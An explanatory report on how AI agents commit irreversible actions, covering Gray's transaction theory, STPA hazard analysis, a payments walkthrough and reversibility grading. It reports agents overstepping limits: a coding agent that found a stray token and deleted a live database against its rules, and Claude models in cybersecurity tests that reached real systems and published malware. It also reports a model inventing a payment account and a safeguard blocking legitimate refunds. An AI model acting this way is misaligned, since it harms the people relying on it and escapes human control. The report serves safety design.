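# Irreversible actions in AI-enabled systems: finding where they are committed, catching silent model failure and designing human override

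## What an irreversible action is and where it is committed

An irreversible action is one whose effects the people responsible for it cannot undo, or cannot remedy without unacceptable losses. Sending money to a stranger is usually irreversible, as is wiping the only copy of a database, injecting a drug or driving a vehicle into a junction. The decision to take such an action now often comes from an AI model. Software uses the model's output as a payee, a file name, a dose or a steering angle, and in some systems nobody looks at that output before it takes effect.

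A model turns an input into an output, which is only text or numbers until something acts on it. A payment service, a database or an infusion pump might act on it, or an employee who does what the screen shows. Each of these has authority, meaning the practical power to cause an effect, which can come from a password, a software interface, a motor or an official post. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as databases, browsers and payment services, so its outputs can reach a component with authority without going through a person first.

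The definition of an irreversible action should take cost into account. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which presents a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, likewise treats an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. For example, a duplicate order of printer paper can be returned to the shop, but a duplicate order of a custom-built machine probably can't, even though the same software sent both orders in the same way.

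### Gray's three classes of action

Database engineers worked through much of this decades before AI agents. In *The Transaction Concept*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1981) applied an idea from contract law to computer records. A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or all leave no trace. Moving €100 between two accounts takes a debit and a credit, and if the machine fails after the debit but before the credit, the database has to put the €100 back. A transaction commits when the whole group takes effect and aborts when the system gives it up. Gray compared this to a wedding, where either party can walk away until the "I do".

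Aborting only works if the system can take back what it has already done, so Gray sorted actions by that test:

- An unprotected action needs no undoing, because nothing depends on it. Writing to a temporary file is an example.
- A protected action is one that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts. Ordinary changes to a database are protected: the system logs the old value beside the new one and can write the old value back.
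- A real action is one that nobody can undo once it has happened. Gray's examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Under Gray's rule, real actions wait until the transaction has committed. While the transaction runs, the system only logs that the action is due. After the commit, it performs the logged actions. Each log entry carries an identifier, such as a sequence number, so that if the machine crashes partway through and restarts, it can recognise and discard duplicates. A cash machine built this way checks the balance and records the debit before it dispenses any cash, so if the check fails, there is no cash to recover.

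A protected action can be undone because the database keeps the old value and hides the new one from everyone else until the commit. Cash in a customer's pocket meets neither condition, so the bank can't undo handing over the notes in the same way. Gray illustrated the difference with Theseus, whose string led him back out of the labyrinth but could not bring the Minotaur back to life. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into classes of reversibility. For an action to be reversible, it requires a full record of the earlier state, the power to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider who has already seen, received or acted on the change.

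An action that cannot be undone can only be compensated for, by a further action that makes good its effect without restoring the earlier state. Gray noted that if an employer has underpaid someone, the remedy is a second payment. The first payment stays in the books. Compensation can also be worthless. *Jim Gray at IBM*, a tribute by Lindsay, also a researcher at IBM, gives the example of a fired missile, for which the compensation might be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

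Gray was less sure how well the scheme would work beyond the transactions it suited, which lasted a second or two inside one organisation. It did not fit a travel agent's work, because each flight or hotel booking commits with a different company long before the whole trip is settled, and the agent can reverse it only with a later cancellation. An AI agent working through a long task across several outside services is in much the same position.

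### The commit point

The commit point is the step after which an action's effect exists in the world and nobody can simply withdraw it. It is easy to find in a database. Lindsay describes it as a single write to permanent storage, before which the transaction can vanish and after which it survives a power cut.

Outside the database, it takes some work to find where an action is committed, and an agent's own software is a poor guide. As *Revisable by Design* observes, a developer can always cut the agent's working text back to an earlier point, but that does not undo the changes the agent has already made elsewhere. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which analyses systems of several agents sharing one store of data, makes the same distinction. The shared store can commit or abort an operation as a whole, while emails and payments go out one by one during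 the operation and are not undone if it aborts. Some designs, including *Cordon* (2026), hold such effects back until the commit, but a given system may not. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

The commit point is very often in a component that the model's builders never touched. It may be a mail server that accepts a message, the shutter of a cash machine, or a clause in a law or contract. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), which governs payment services in the European Union, a payer generally cannot revoke a payment order once the payer's bank has received it, even if the money has not moved yet. Gray described the same gap between losing control and seeing the effect in transactions spread over several computers, where each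 computer can no longer back out once it reports that it is ready, before the coordinator announces the commit. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that under American law, a commercial payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the order.

A clerk's routine can also be a commit point, and it is easy to miss. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades drafting something for a person as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible. That is right as long as the person checks the draft. If a clerk copies every proposed payment into the bank's website without checking it, the model's output determines where the money goes, even though the clerk submits the payment.

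### Loud and silent failure

A loud failure produces a signal that something went wrong. Suppose a payment goes to an account that has since closed. Under the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook* (2024), the common rules for ordinary euro transfers, the payee's bank returns the money with a reason code within three banking business days of settlement. The payment had already left, but the harm is a few days' delay. Gray wanted computer parts to fail in a similar way, and called a module fail-fast if it either works correctly or detects its own fault and does nothing.

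A silent failure is a wrong output or missing action that produces no error, alarm or visible sign when it happens. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. The instruction looked like any other, and the model could write it without using a tool that might have returned an error. The commit point was outside the model, since the money would have left when a customer pressed send in a payment app.

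An action can succeed and still produce an error message. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a response can time out after the write has committed. An agent that treats the timeout as a refusal and tries again may make the same payment twice, which Gray's numbered log entries were meant to prevent.

### Four forms of human override

Human override is any means by which a person refuses, delays, stops or reverses what an automated system does. Each of these four forms has its own deadline.

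Under prior approval, the system waits until a person agrees, even if nobody is there to respond. This control ends when the system releases the action, including when the approver agreed without looking. Under a delayed veto, the action goes ahead at a set time unless a person objects before then, so it also goes ahead if nobody is there.

Stopping means halting a process that is already under way. An instantaneous action, such as deleting a record, has to be stopped before the commit point. Stopping a longer action, such as an infusion or a vehicle's movement, can still limit the damage after it starts. A stop must also reach the component that holds the authority. Undoing comes after the commit and is possible only while someone holds the earlier state and has the power to restore it. If undoing requires another party's consent, it can only be requested, and if that party refuses, only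 compensation remains.

### One payment, from scan to settlement

A hypothetical accounts office pays 2,000 supplier invoices every working day. A model reads each scanned invoice and proposes a payee, an account and an amount. A payment service, which is ordinary software, gathers the proposals into a file that the bank receives at 16:00. After that, the office can recover the money only if the payee agrees to return it.

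Real companies are close to this. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, an agent from the software company Coupa put together 14 batches containing 2,395 payments, worth $20.1 million, in its first five weeks of live use in 2026. A person or a separate system still had to release the money. The invented office handles nearly as many payments in a day.

An invoice for €4,800 arrives from a stationery supplier. It shows the supplier's account number and, in small print, the delivery company's. The model proposes paying the delivery company's account. The failure is silent because the account exists, the amount is right and every field is filled in.

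| Time | What happens | Last moment for |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A clerk scans the invoice and the model makes its proposal | (all four forms still ahead) |
| 15:00 | The payment service closes the day's list | Approving beforehand |
| 15:45 | The payment service signs the file, after which nobody can take out a single payment | Vetoing |
| 16:00 | The bank receives the file: the commit point | Stopping |
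| Days or weeks later | The payee answers a request to return the money | Undoing |

Until 15:00 the proposal is a row in the office's database, a protected action in Gray's terms, and anyone with access can correct it. The office could require an employee to approve each row before the list closes. From 15:00 the payment goes ahead by default, but someone who notices the carrier's account can still remove it. After 15:45, holding back the €4,800 means stopping the whole file and delaying 1,999 other payments. Switching off the model at 15:30 would not affect this invoice, because the model has already processed it and the payment service has the file.

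The order is committed at 16:00, partly because of how the office schedules its payments. If the office sent the file at 10:00 for payment the same day, the European rule on revocation would make the commit point six hours earlier. If it agreed a later payment date with the bank, it could revoke the orders until the end of the business day before that date.

The bank then checks that the instruction is authentic and that the account number has a plausible format, and the carrier's number passes. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). That check could catch this error if the office uses it and somebody acts on the warning. It would do less against a forged invoice on which the name and the account match. If the payment goes through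 to the carrier's account, the bank has executed the order correctly under the directive of the European Parliament and Council, because it paid the account number it was given.

The money reaches the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. "Only if the payee agrees" is slightly stricter than the European Payments Council's rules. The office's bank can recall a payment, but only for duplicates, technical problems and fraud. A recall that starts before settlement cancels the payment. After settlement, some payees' banks may return the money without asking the payee. A wrong account number from the office's own software might count as a technical problem, though the office would be unwise to rely on that. Otherwise, its bank can send a single request for the money's return, and must warn the office that the outcome depends on the payee's consent.

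The payee's bank has 15 banking business days to reply. If the carrier refuses, the €4,800 is not returned. The office's bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If those efforts fail, the bank must give the office, on written request, the information it needs for a legal claim.

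## Finding the component that can commit an irreversible action

The model that proposed the wrong account for the €4,800 invoice had no password for the bank and no connection to it. Anyone who began with the model and listed the tools it could use would have found nothing dangerous. It is safer to begin with the harm and work back to whatever could cause it, in four steps:

1. List the losses that the organisation cannot accept, such as money sent to a stranger, without naming a cause.
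2. List every boundary where an effect leaves the system. A bank connection is one, and so are an outgoing mail server, a command that deletes stored data, a pump's motor and a screen whose instructions staff carry out.
3. At each boundary, find whatever holds authority there. Then find what supplies that component with commands or data, and keep going back until you reach the edge of what the organisation controls.
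4. Ask of each component on the way whether its wrong command alone would cause the loss.

The third step is easier to carry out from the system that receives the instructions. A bank can list every user and key whose payment instructions it accepts, while an office's own diagrams show only the software that is supposed to send them. A cloud provider can likewise list the access tokens it accepts, which are strings of characters that software uses as passwords.

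The fourth step is to assume that the component issues the worst command it can, at the worst moment, while everything else runs as it would on an ordinary day. If the loss follows, the component can commit the action alone. On an ordinary day, a supervisor may approve 200 items in ten minutes, so a check counts only if it would have refused this command in practice. A limit on the size of a command may not prevent the loss either. For example, if a model sets the rate of an infusion pump that refuses anything above 10 millilitres an hour, the model can still command 9 for a patient who should have 2.

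### The established method: STPA

Engineers in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry use a fuller version of this search called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in a handbook. Older methods deal mainly with parts that break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. In the handbook's account of the Mars Polar Lander, the craft's legs produced false signals as they unfolded. The software treated those signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

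**Losses and hazards.** A loss is any harm that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that designers can do something about and that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. In the invoice office, one loss is money that the office cannot recover, and the matching hazard is a signed file containing an account that does not belong to the supplier. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the signed file must contain only suppliers' own accounts. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because an analyst who writes "the model misreads the invoice" will tend to overlook other ways for a wrong account to get into the file.

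The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up, so a component's height shows its authority. Each controller, whether a person or a program, has a rule for choosing commands and an internal model of what it controls, which the handbook calls a process model. A downward arrow means only that one component can send another a command, which the other may not carry out. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a fault. In the office, for example, it shows that the payment service signs the file but receives no feedback about whose accounts are in it.

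**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in turn and asks how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas use four categories, which they consider complete. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, split them into a checklist of six:

| The command is | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody removes the carrier's account from the list |
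| Wrong | The payment service signs a file that contains the carrier's account |
| Mistimed | A clerk sends the correction at 15:50, after the signing |
| Out of order | The service signs the file and then checks the accounts |
| Too long | A pump keeps running after the patient has had the full dose |
| Stopped early | A hold on a suspicious payment lapses before anyone has looked at it |

The last two apply only to commands that have a duration. Each entry has to state the actual circumstances that make the command unsafe, since signing the file is harmless on most days. The controller's assumptions about those circumstances belong in the next step, as a possible cause. The analyst lists an unsafe command even when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail. This makes STPA stricter than the single-component test, which leaves working safeguards in place.

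**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur. The controller may follow a faulty rule, or its picture of the situation may be wrong because feedback was late, missing or misread. A correct command can also go wrong before it takes effect. The handbook describes a planned test in which a Navy pilot gave the command to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the aircraft's software substituted and fired a better-placed missile, which was live. Apparently, no one involved knew the software could do this. Anyone looking for commit points should therefore ask whether the last component in the chain can change the command it receives.

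### What trials on AI systems found

Engineers have used STPA on machines for years but have only recently begun to apply it to the most capable AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). In the broadest trial, *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed three very different products: a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses with no person involved, and one that turns text into images for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams of how these products are developed and used, and found that the method's concepts carried over with few changes.

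Many of the problems they found lay outside the model. Teams that built models often relied on data another group had collected earlier, and had no way to report faults to that group. Developers could control a model's training data and design but not what it learned, which made it hard to draw a useful boundary around the model. None of the three systems was an agent, and the trial did not compare STPA with another method.

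Hong and colleagues tried a modified version on a simple app that recommends walking trails. With help from the language model GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They say they would not otherwise have considered that the app might send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. Using the checklist, they also found that they had added a monitoring dashboard as a safeguard but no procedure to ensure that anyone looked at it.

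The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is weaker. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found everything the older methods did, and more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports the claim about what STPA finds. Participants who used it scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those who listed the ways each part could fail, and 21% higher than those who traced an accident back through a tree of faults. They also took 22 minutes longer than the first group and 28 minutes longer than the second, so the claim about cost does not seem to hold for newcomers working on a small exercise.

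The most common complaint is how much labour the method takes. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That makes the effort worthwhile for a large company, but a small office does not have five months. Language models can reduce the work, and Hong and colleagues spent less than $2 generating the hazards for all 145 losses. Someone still has to judge the results, and even their merged list had 50 hazards, far more than the seven to ten that the handbook recommends. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) adds that a language model used for safety analysis needs its own hazard analysis.

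The results also depend on who does the analysis. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that analysts may draw different control structures, and every later step depends on that drawing. A fixed series of modelling steps seemed to help, although nobody in that project tested whether separate analysts would reach the same result. A simple precaution is to have two people draw the structure separately and compare their drawings.

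STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random the way a worn bearing does, so a failure rate for them would mean little. The analyst can use STPA to rank hazards by the size of the loss, but not by how often they will occur. Anyone deciding how much to spend on a safeguard will need other evidence of how likely the hazard is.

### Commit points that diagrams leave out

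A control diagram contains only the routes its author knows about. Some kinds of route are missing so often that it makes sense to check for each of them specifically.

**Default timeouts.** Leveson and Thomas warn that a controller may substitute a default value for feedback that never arrives. For example, if an approval screen treats ten minutes of silence as a yes, the timer approves the action whenever the approver is away that long. Reviewers can find these defaults by checking what each waiting step does when no response arrives.

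**Notifications that trigger other software.** A message meant only to inform somebody becomes a command once a program acts on it. For example, a model might write in a support ticket that a supplier has confirmed new bank details, and a rule in the ticketing software might then update the supplier's record, even though the model has no access to it. In the handbook, labelling a command as feedback is a minor error because a later step examines faulty feedback as well. That step is little help if the arrow is missing from the diagram altogether.

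**Tools that only read.** *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted STPA to a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the listing tool changes nothing. However, the tool's output is now in the model's context, and the model can copy any part of it into an email.

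The single-component test would clear the listing tool, so each tool that reads private data also needs to be tested with each tool that sends anything out. Doshi and colleagues wrote a rule against this hazard, to be enforced by software outside the agent, that no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. They built a formal model of the tools and used a program to search it for sequences of steps that broke the rule. The program quickly found leaks when the rule was not in force, but found none within the limits of the search when it was. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rule. These results check only the design, because the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rule.

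**Staff who only relay an output.** The sepsis system that Rismani and colleagues studied gives a warning, and a doctor makes the final decision. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the warning, they argue, the system constrains the doctor and belongs above the doctor in the diagram. To tell whether someone makes the decision or only relays the output, it is more useful to find out how often they have refused an output and what other information they had than to look at their job title.

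**Test environments connected to the real world.** In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests asked the models to break into fictional targets. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, and says neither company knew of it at the time. In one incident, the model published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

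In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had changed its view, and it now says the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

Both can be true, and whoever draws up the inventory can address the isolation without settling the question about the models. The network determines what a component can reach, regardless of its prompt, so the inventory needs to include the result of trying to connect to the outside from the test machine. Anthropic lists checking every internet path before testing among the measures that could have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK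 AI Security Institute had intentionally given a Claude model a live internet connection for a test. A test with deliberate internet access needs the same inventory as a live product.

**Stray credentials.** A password or token left in a file gives its authority to any program that can read the file. In April 2026, an AI agent used one to delete a company's live database.

### The PocketOS deletion

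PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its founder, Crane, wrote an account of the deletion, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the company was still without its data. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, it ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It had not been given a token for that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Somebody at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including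 deleting volumes.

The agent deleted the volume with one request to Railway's API. Nothing required confirmation or checked whether the volume was in use. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

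Working back from the loss of the rental firms' bookings leads to the boundary, which is Railway's command for deleting a volume. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, explains that two routes led to that command. A person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that used the older interface deleted it immediately. An inventory needs a line for each route, because a single line for "delete volume" would have recorded the 48 hours and left out the immediate deletion.

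On the unprotected route, any holder of a sufficiently broad token had authority, so any program that could read the file containing the token and send a request over the internet had it too. The agent could do both, although a diagram of the intended arrangement would presumably have connected it only to the staging environment. The answer to the single-component test is yes, because the agent's one wrong command destroyed the data while everything else worked as usual. The backups do not change that answer, because the same command reached them.

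Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had a token for its whole account because Railway's steps for creating a token made that the easiest choice. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit where a program can act but not which operations it can perform there. A token confined to staging would have saved the database, but one created to manage web addresses for the live service might still have been able to delete that service's disks. Whichever account is right, PocketOS did not know what its token could do, and it could have found out only by checking with Railway, because the token's purpose did not indicate its powers.

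Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. The agent's rules prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them, although the wording Crane quotes concerned commands for managing code. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced text listing the rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits a common loss scenario in which a controller is wrong about what it controls and has no feedback to correct the error. But the agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. In its September assessment, Anthropic regretted having drawn strong conclusions about what its models believed from what they said they believed. Clearly, though, the rules were text given to the model, and nothing checked the request against them before Railway carried it out.

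Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS lost, mainly because they date from different days. In a post more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the company had restored its three-month-old backup and lost all later reservations. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data came back "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it. PocketOS therefore probably lost little or no data permanently, although the statement that nothing is missing comes from Railway.

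Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not asked for backups, and these probably made the recovery possible. PocketOS could not access them and did not know whether they would work. The deletion was therefore irreversible for PocketOS, which was responsible for the data, even though someone else later reversed it. The recovery did not help the customers who had turned up on Saturday.

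Abdelwahab had described Railway's delayed deletion of volumes before the incident, so the company already had the remedy but had left it off one route, the programming interface. It has since added the 48-hour delay there, for volumes and their backups. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an automated reply from August told a customer that a volume would remain for 48 hours and that nobody could shorten this. An agent with the same token could presumably still order a deletion, but the commit point is now two days later.

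### The invoice office's table of authority

For the invented office, the loss is money that it cannot recover, and the boundary is the bank's acceptance of a signed file at 16:00. Nobody at the office has to approve individual payments. The bank's records show that it has accepted the office's signing key from two machines. One is the payment service, and the other is a test copy that a contractor set up last year with the live key.

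The model is in the table even though it has no credential, because the payment service uses its proposals unchanged. Neither the name check nor the employee who can remove payments before 15:45 can lose money by giving a wrong command, but if either fails to act, an error made elsewhere can go through, so the office also needs the "absent" line of the STPA checklist.

| Component | Where its authority comes from | Worst command it can issue | Would that alone lose the money? |
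|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice model | The payment service uses its proposals unchanged | Propose a stranger's account | Yes |
| Clerk who scans invoices | Can edit any proposal until 15:00 | Replace a correct account with a wrong one | Yes |
| Database administrator | Can edit the list at any time before the signing | Change accounts at 15:44, too late for anyone to notice | Yes |
| Timer that closes the list | The payment service obeys it | Close the list at 10:00 | No, but it leaves less time for corrections |
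| Employee who can remove payments | Access to the closed list until 15:45 | Remove a valid payment | No, the supplier is paid late |
| Payment service | Signing key and bank connection | Alter every account in the file | Yes, for all 2,000 payments |
| Test copy of the payment service | The same signing key | Send practice payments to the bank | Yes, at any hour |
| Payee-name check | Can warn the office but not refuse a payment | Report a match where there is none | No, the account must already be wrong |
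| Bank | Holds the office's money | Pay an account that is not in the file | Yes, but the office would have a claim against the bank |

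## Grading how far each action can be undone

A grade is a judgement, made before an action happens, of what recovering from it would take. If a clerk in the invoice office types a wrong account at 09:15, a colleague can correct it in seconds, but the office cannot take back the payment service's file once the bank has it. The office's table makes typing the entry and sending the file look equally dangerous. A grade also has to specify who would be recovering, because Railway could reverse the PocketOS deletion but PocketOS could not.

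### The five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi use a scale from R0 to R4 to grade how far an action can be undone, which is finer than Gray's three classes. They applied it to tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for an agent | Example from their registry |
|---|---|---|---|
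| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Read rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Act, then notify | Save a version of some files in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Close a browser tab |
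| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act without approval | Run a query that changes a database |

R1 is the strictest grade because it requires all three conditions for a reversible action: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to restore that state without help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. An audit log can meet only the first condition. Railway's off-site backup met the first condition for PocketOS but not the second, because only Railway could use it.

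An action takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The class can depend on the details of the call, but an analyst should lower it only for a narrow form of the call that is known to be harmless. The absence of a dangerous word does not show that a call is harmless. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it may call a function that does more than read.

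An organisation can also move an action down to R1 by saving the current state just before the call. The software must confirm the save before making the call, and if the save fails, the original class applies. A saved copy of a private file cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

Analysts disagree about how to grade messages. Waghmare and Sufi put anything meant for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it, because its readers may remember it. *Revisable by Design*, which uses four classes, counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo disclosing a patient's diagnosis. The same tool can send both kinds of email, so R4 is the safer starting point.

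### How reliable the grades are

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model. It puts 333 in R0. Of the 203 that can have an effect, 31 are in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the 203 are irreversible. These are draft labels for tools, and they don't measure how often agents use each one.

Developers can attach hints to an MCP tool, such as that it only reads data or that it can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into classes, and 118 of these differed from the registry's classes, with 85 stricter and 33 more lenient. No combination of hints produced R2, because hints cannot express compensation. The lenient cases matter most for safety, and they include ten tools that the registry puts in R4 but whose hints amounted to "read-only".

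The registry may be wrong about some of these too. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, agreeing with the registry on 75, rating 67 higher and rating six lower. They mostly agreed at the ends of the scale, on 28 of the 34 tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4. But Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools in R1 there, and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. This is a concern because R1, where the labels are least certain, lets an agent change something before telling anyone.

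The review is weak evidence either way. Sufi is a co-author, worked alone, and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. For instance, it put a browser search tool in R0, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. The two authors planned a comparison among three people but did not carry it out, and they say the match rate does not measure accuracy. Their software followed its own rules in all 738 cases they checked, but that can't show that the rules are right.

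### Testing whether an undo works

Trying the recovery gives more useful evidence. Waghmare and Sufi carried out actions on small test files and databases, ran the supposed undo and compared the result with the starting state. They chose cases to challenge particular claims, so their results can't be used to estimate how often recovery succeeds in general.

Git keeps successive versions of a project's files. In the trials, its usual command for undoing a saved version worked in ordinary cases, but if the agent had saved in the middle of merging two lines of work, it lost the markers that show a merge is under way. In the database program SQLite, deleting a newly created table normally restored the database, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind. That leftover table is a reason to put table creation in R2.

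For the query in R4, the database committed each update before the tool returned, so a later rollback command could not undo it. When the researchers had saved the old values beforehand, a second update restored them.

Closing a browser tab lost unsaved text in some tests but not in others. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text from a richer editor. The browsers' settings and the test methods differed, so the cause may not be the browser itself, but nobody could have predicted these outcomes from the tool's name.

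### When restoring a snapshot destroys later work

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a shared document at 10:00, just after the software saved a snapshot. A colleague adds a paragraph at 11:00, and at noon somebody notices the mistake and restores the snapshot. This deletes the colleague's paragraph, but a test that compares the document with its state before the mistake would pass, because the two match exactly.

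Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of recovering a file, with four versions of the text in each situation. All four versions gave the same result every time:

| Since the agent's mistake | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the file | Removes the mistake | Removes the mistake | Removes the mistake |
| A colleague has edited another paragraph | Removes the mistake and the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the mistake and keeps the colleague's work |
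| A colleague has edited the same line | Removes the mistake and the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

A three-way merge compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes. If it can't separate the edits, it leaves the file for a person to resolve. This is slower but preserves the colleague's work.

The same problem appeared in Git and SQLite. In Git, when a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, going back one version removed the colleague's and kept the agent's. In SQLite, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added to it, and the database again looked exactly as it had at the start.

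A test of an undo should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that legitimate work done since is still there. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, people wrote one after another. They did not test a recovery while someone else was writing, and a write at that moment could defeat a check that the file is unchanged. Anyone relying on R1 in a busy shared system should test that case and repeat the test in later restoration drills.

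### Three ways to assign a grade

A declared registry is the simplest method. People grade each action in advance and record their reasons, and ordinary software looks up the grades. Others can inspect and dispute the entries, but an entry goes out of date when the tool changes.

A registry can also take account of what has already happened in a session. Waghmare and Sufi added a rule that, once the agent has read something, raises to R4 any tool that can send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action, the rule would have paused the action in all 29, against 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. All 11 extra cases depended on treating fetching a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the number of pauses barely changed, at 1,904 against 1,895, so this trial does not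 support the idea that finer grades will reduce the number of approvals.

Software can instead search for an inverse action at the moment of the call. In the system that Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe, people first write a list of which tools undo which. Before each change, POLAR consults the list and the current state of the database and tries to assemble a way back. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1:

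- An exact inverse scores whatever confidence the list's author has assigned to it.
- An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a limit on the amount, scores the same if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- A compensating step scores the confidence multiplied by one minus the loss.
- An action that uses something up or has an effect outside the system scores 0.

For example, a cancellation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. At a loss of 0.20, the same cancellation would score 0.76, so POLAR would refuse the call.

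Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, POLAR most often blocked calls to return delivered goods, which the customer may well have asked for.

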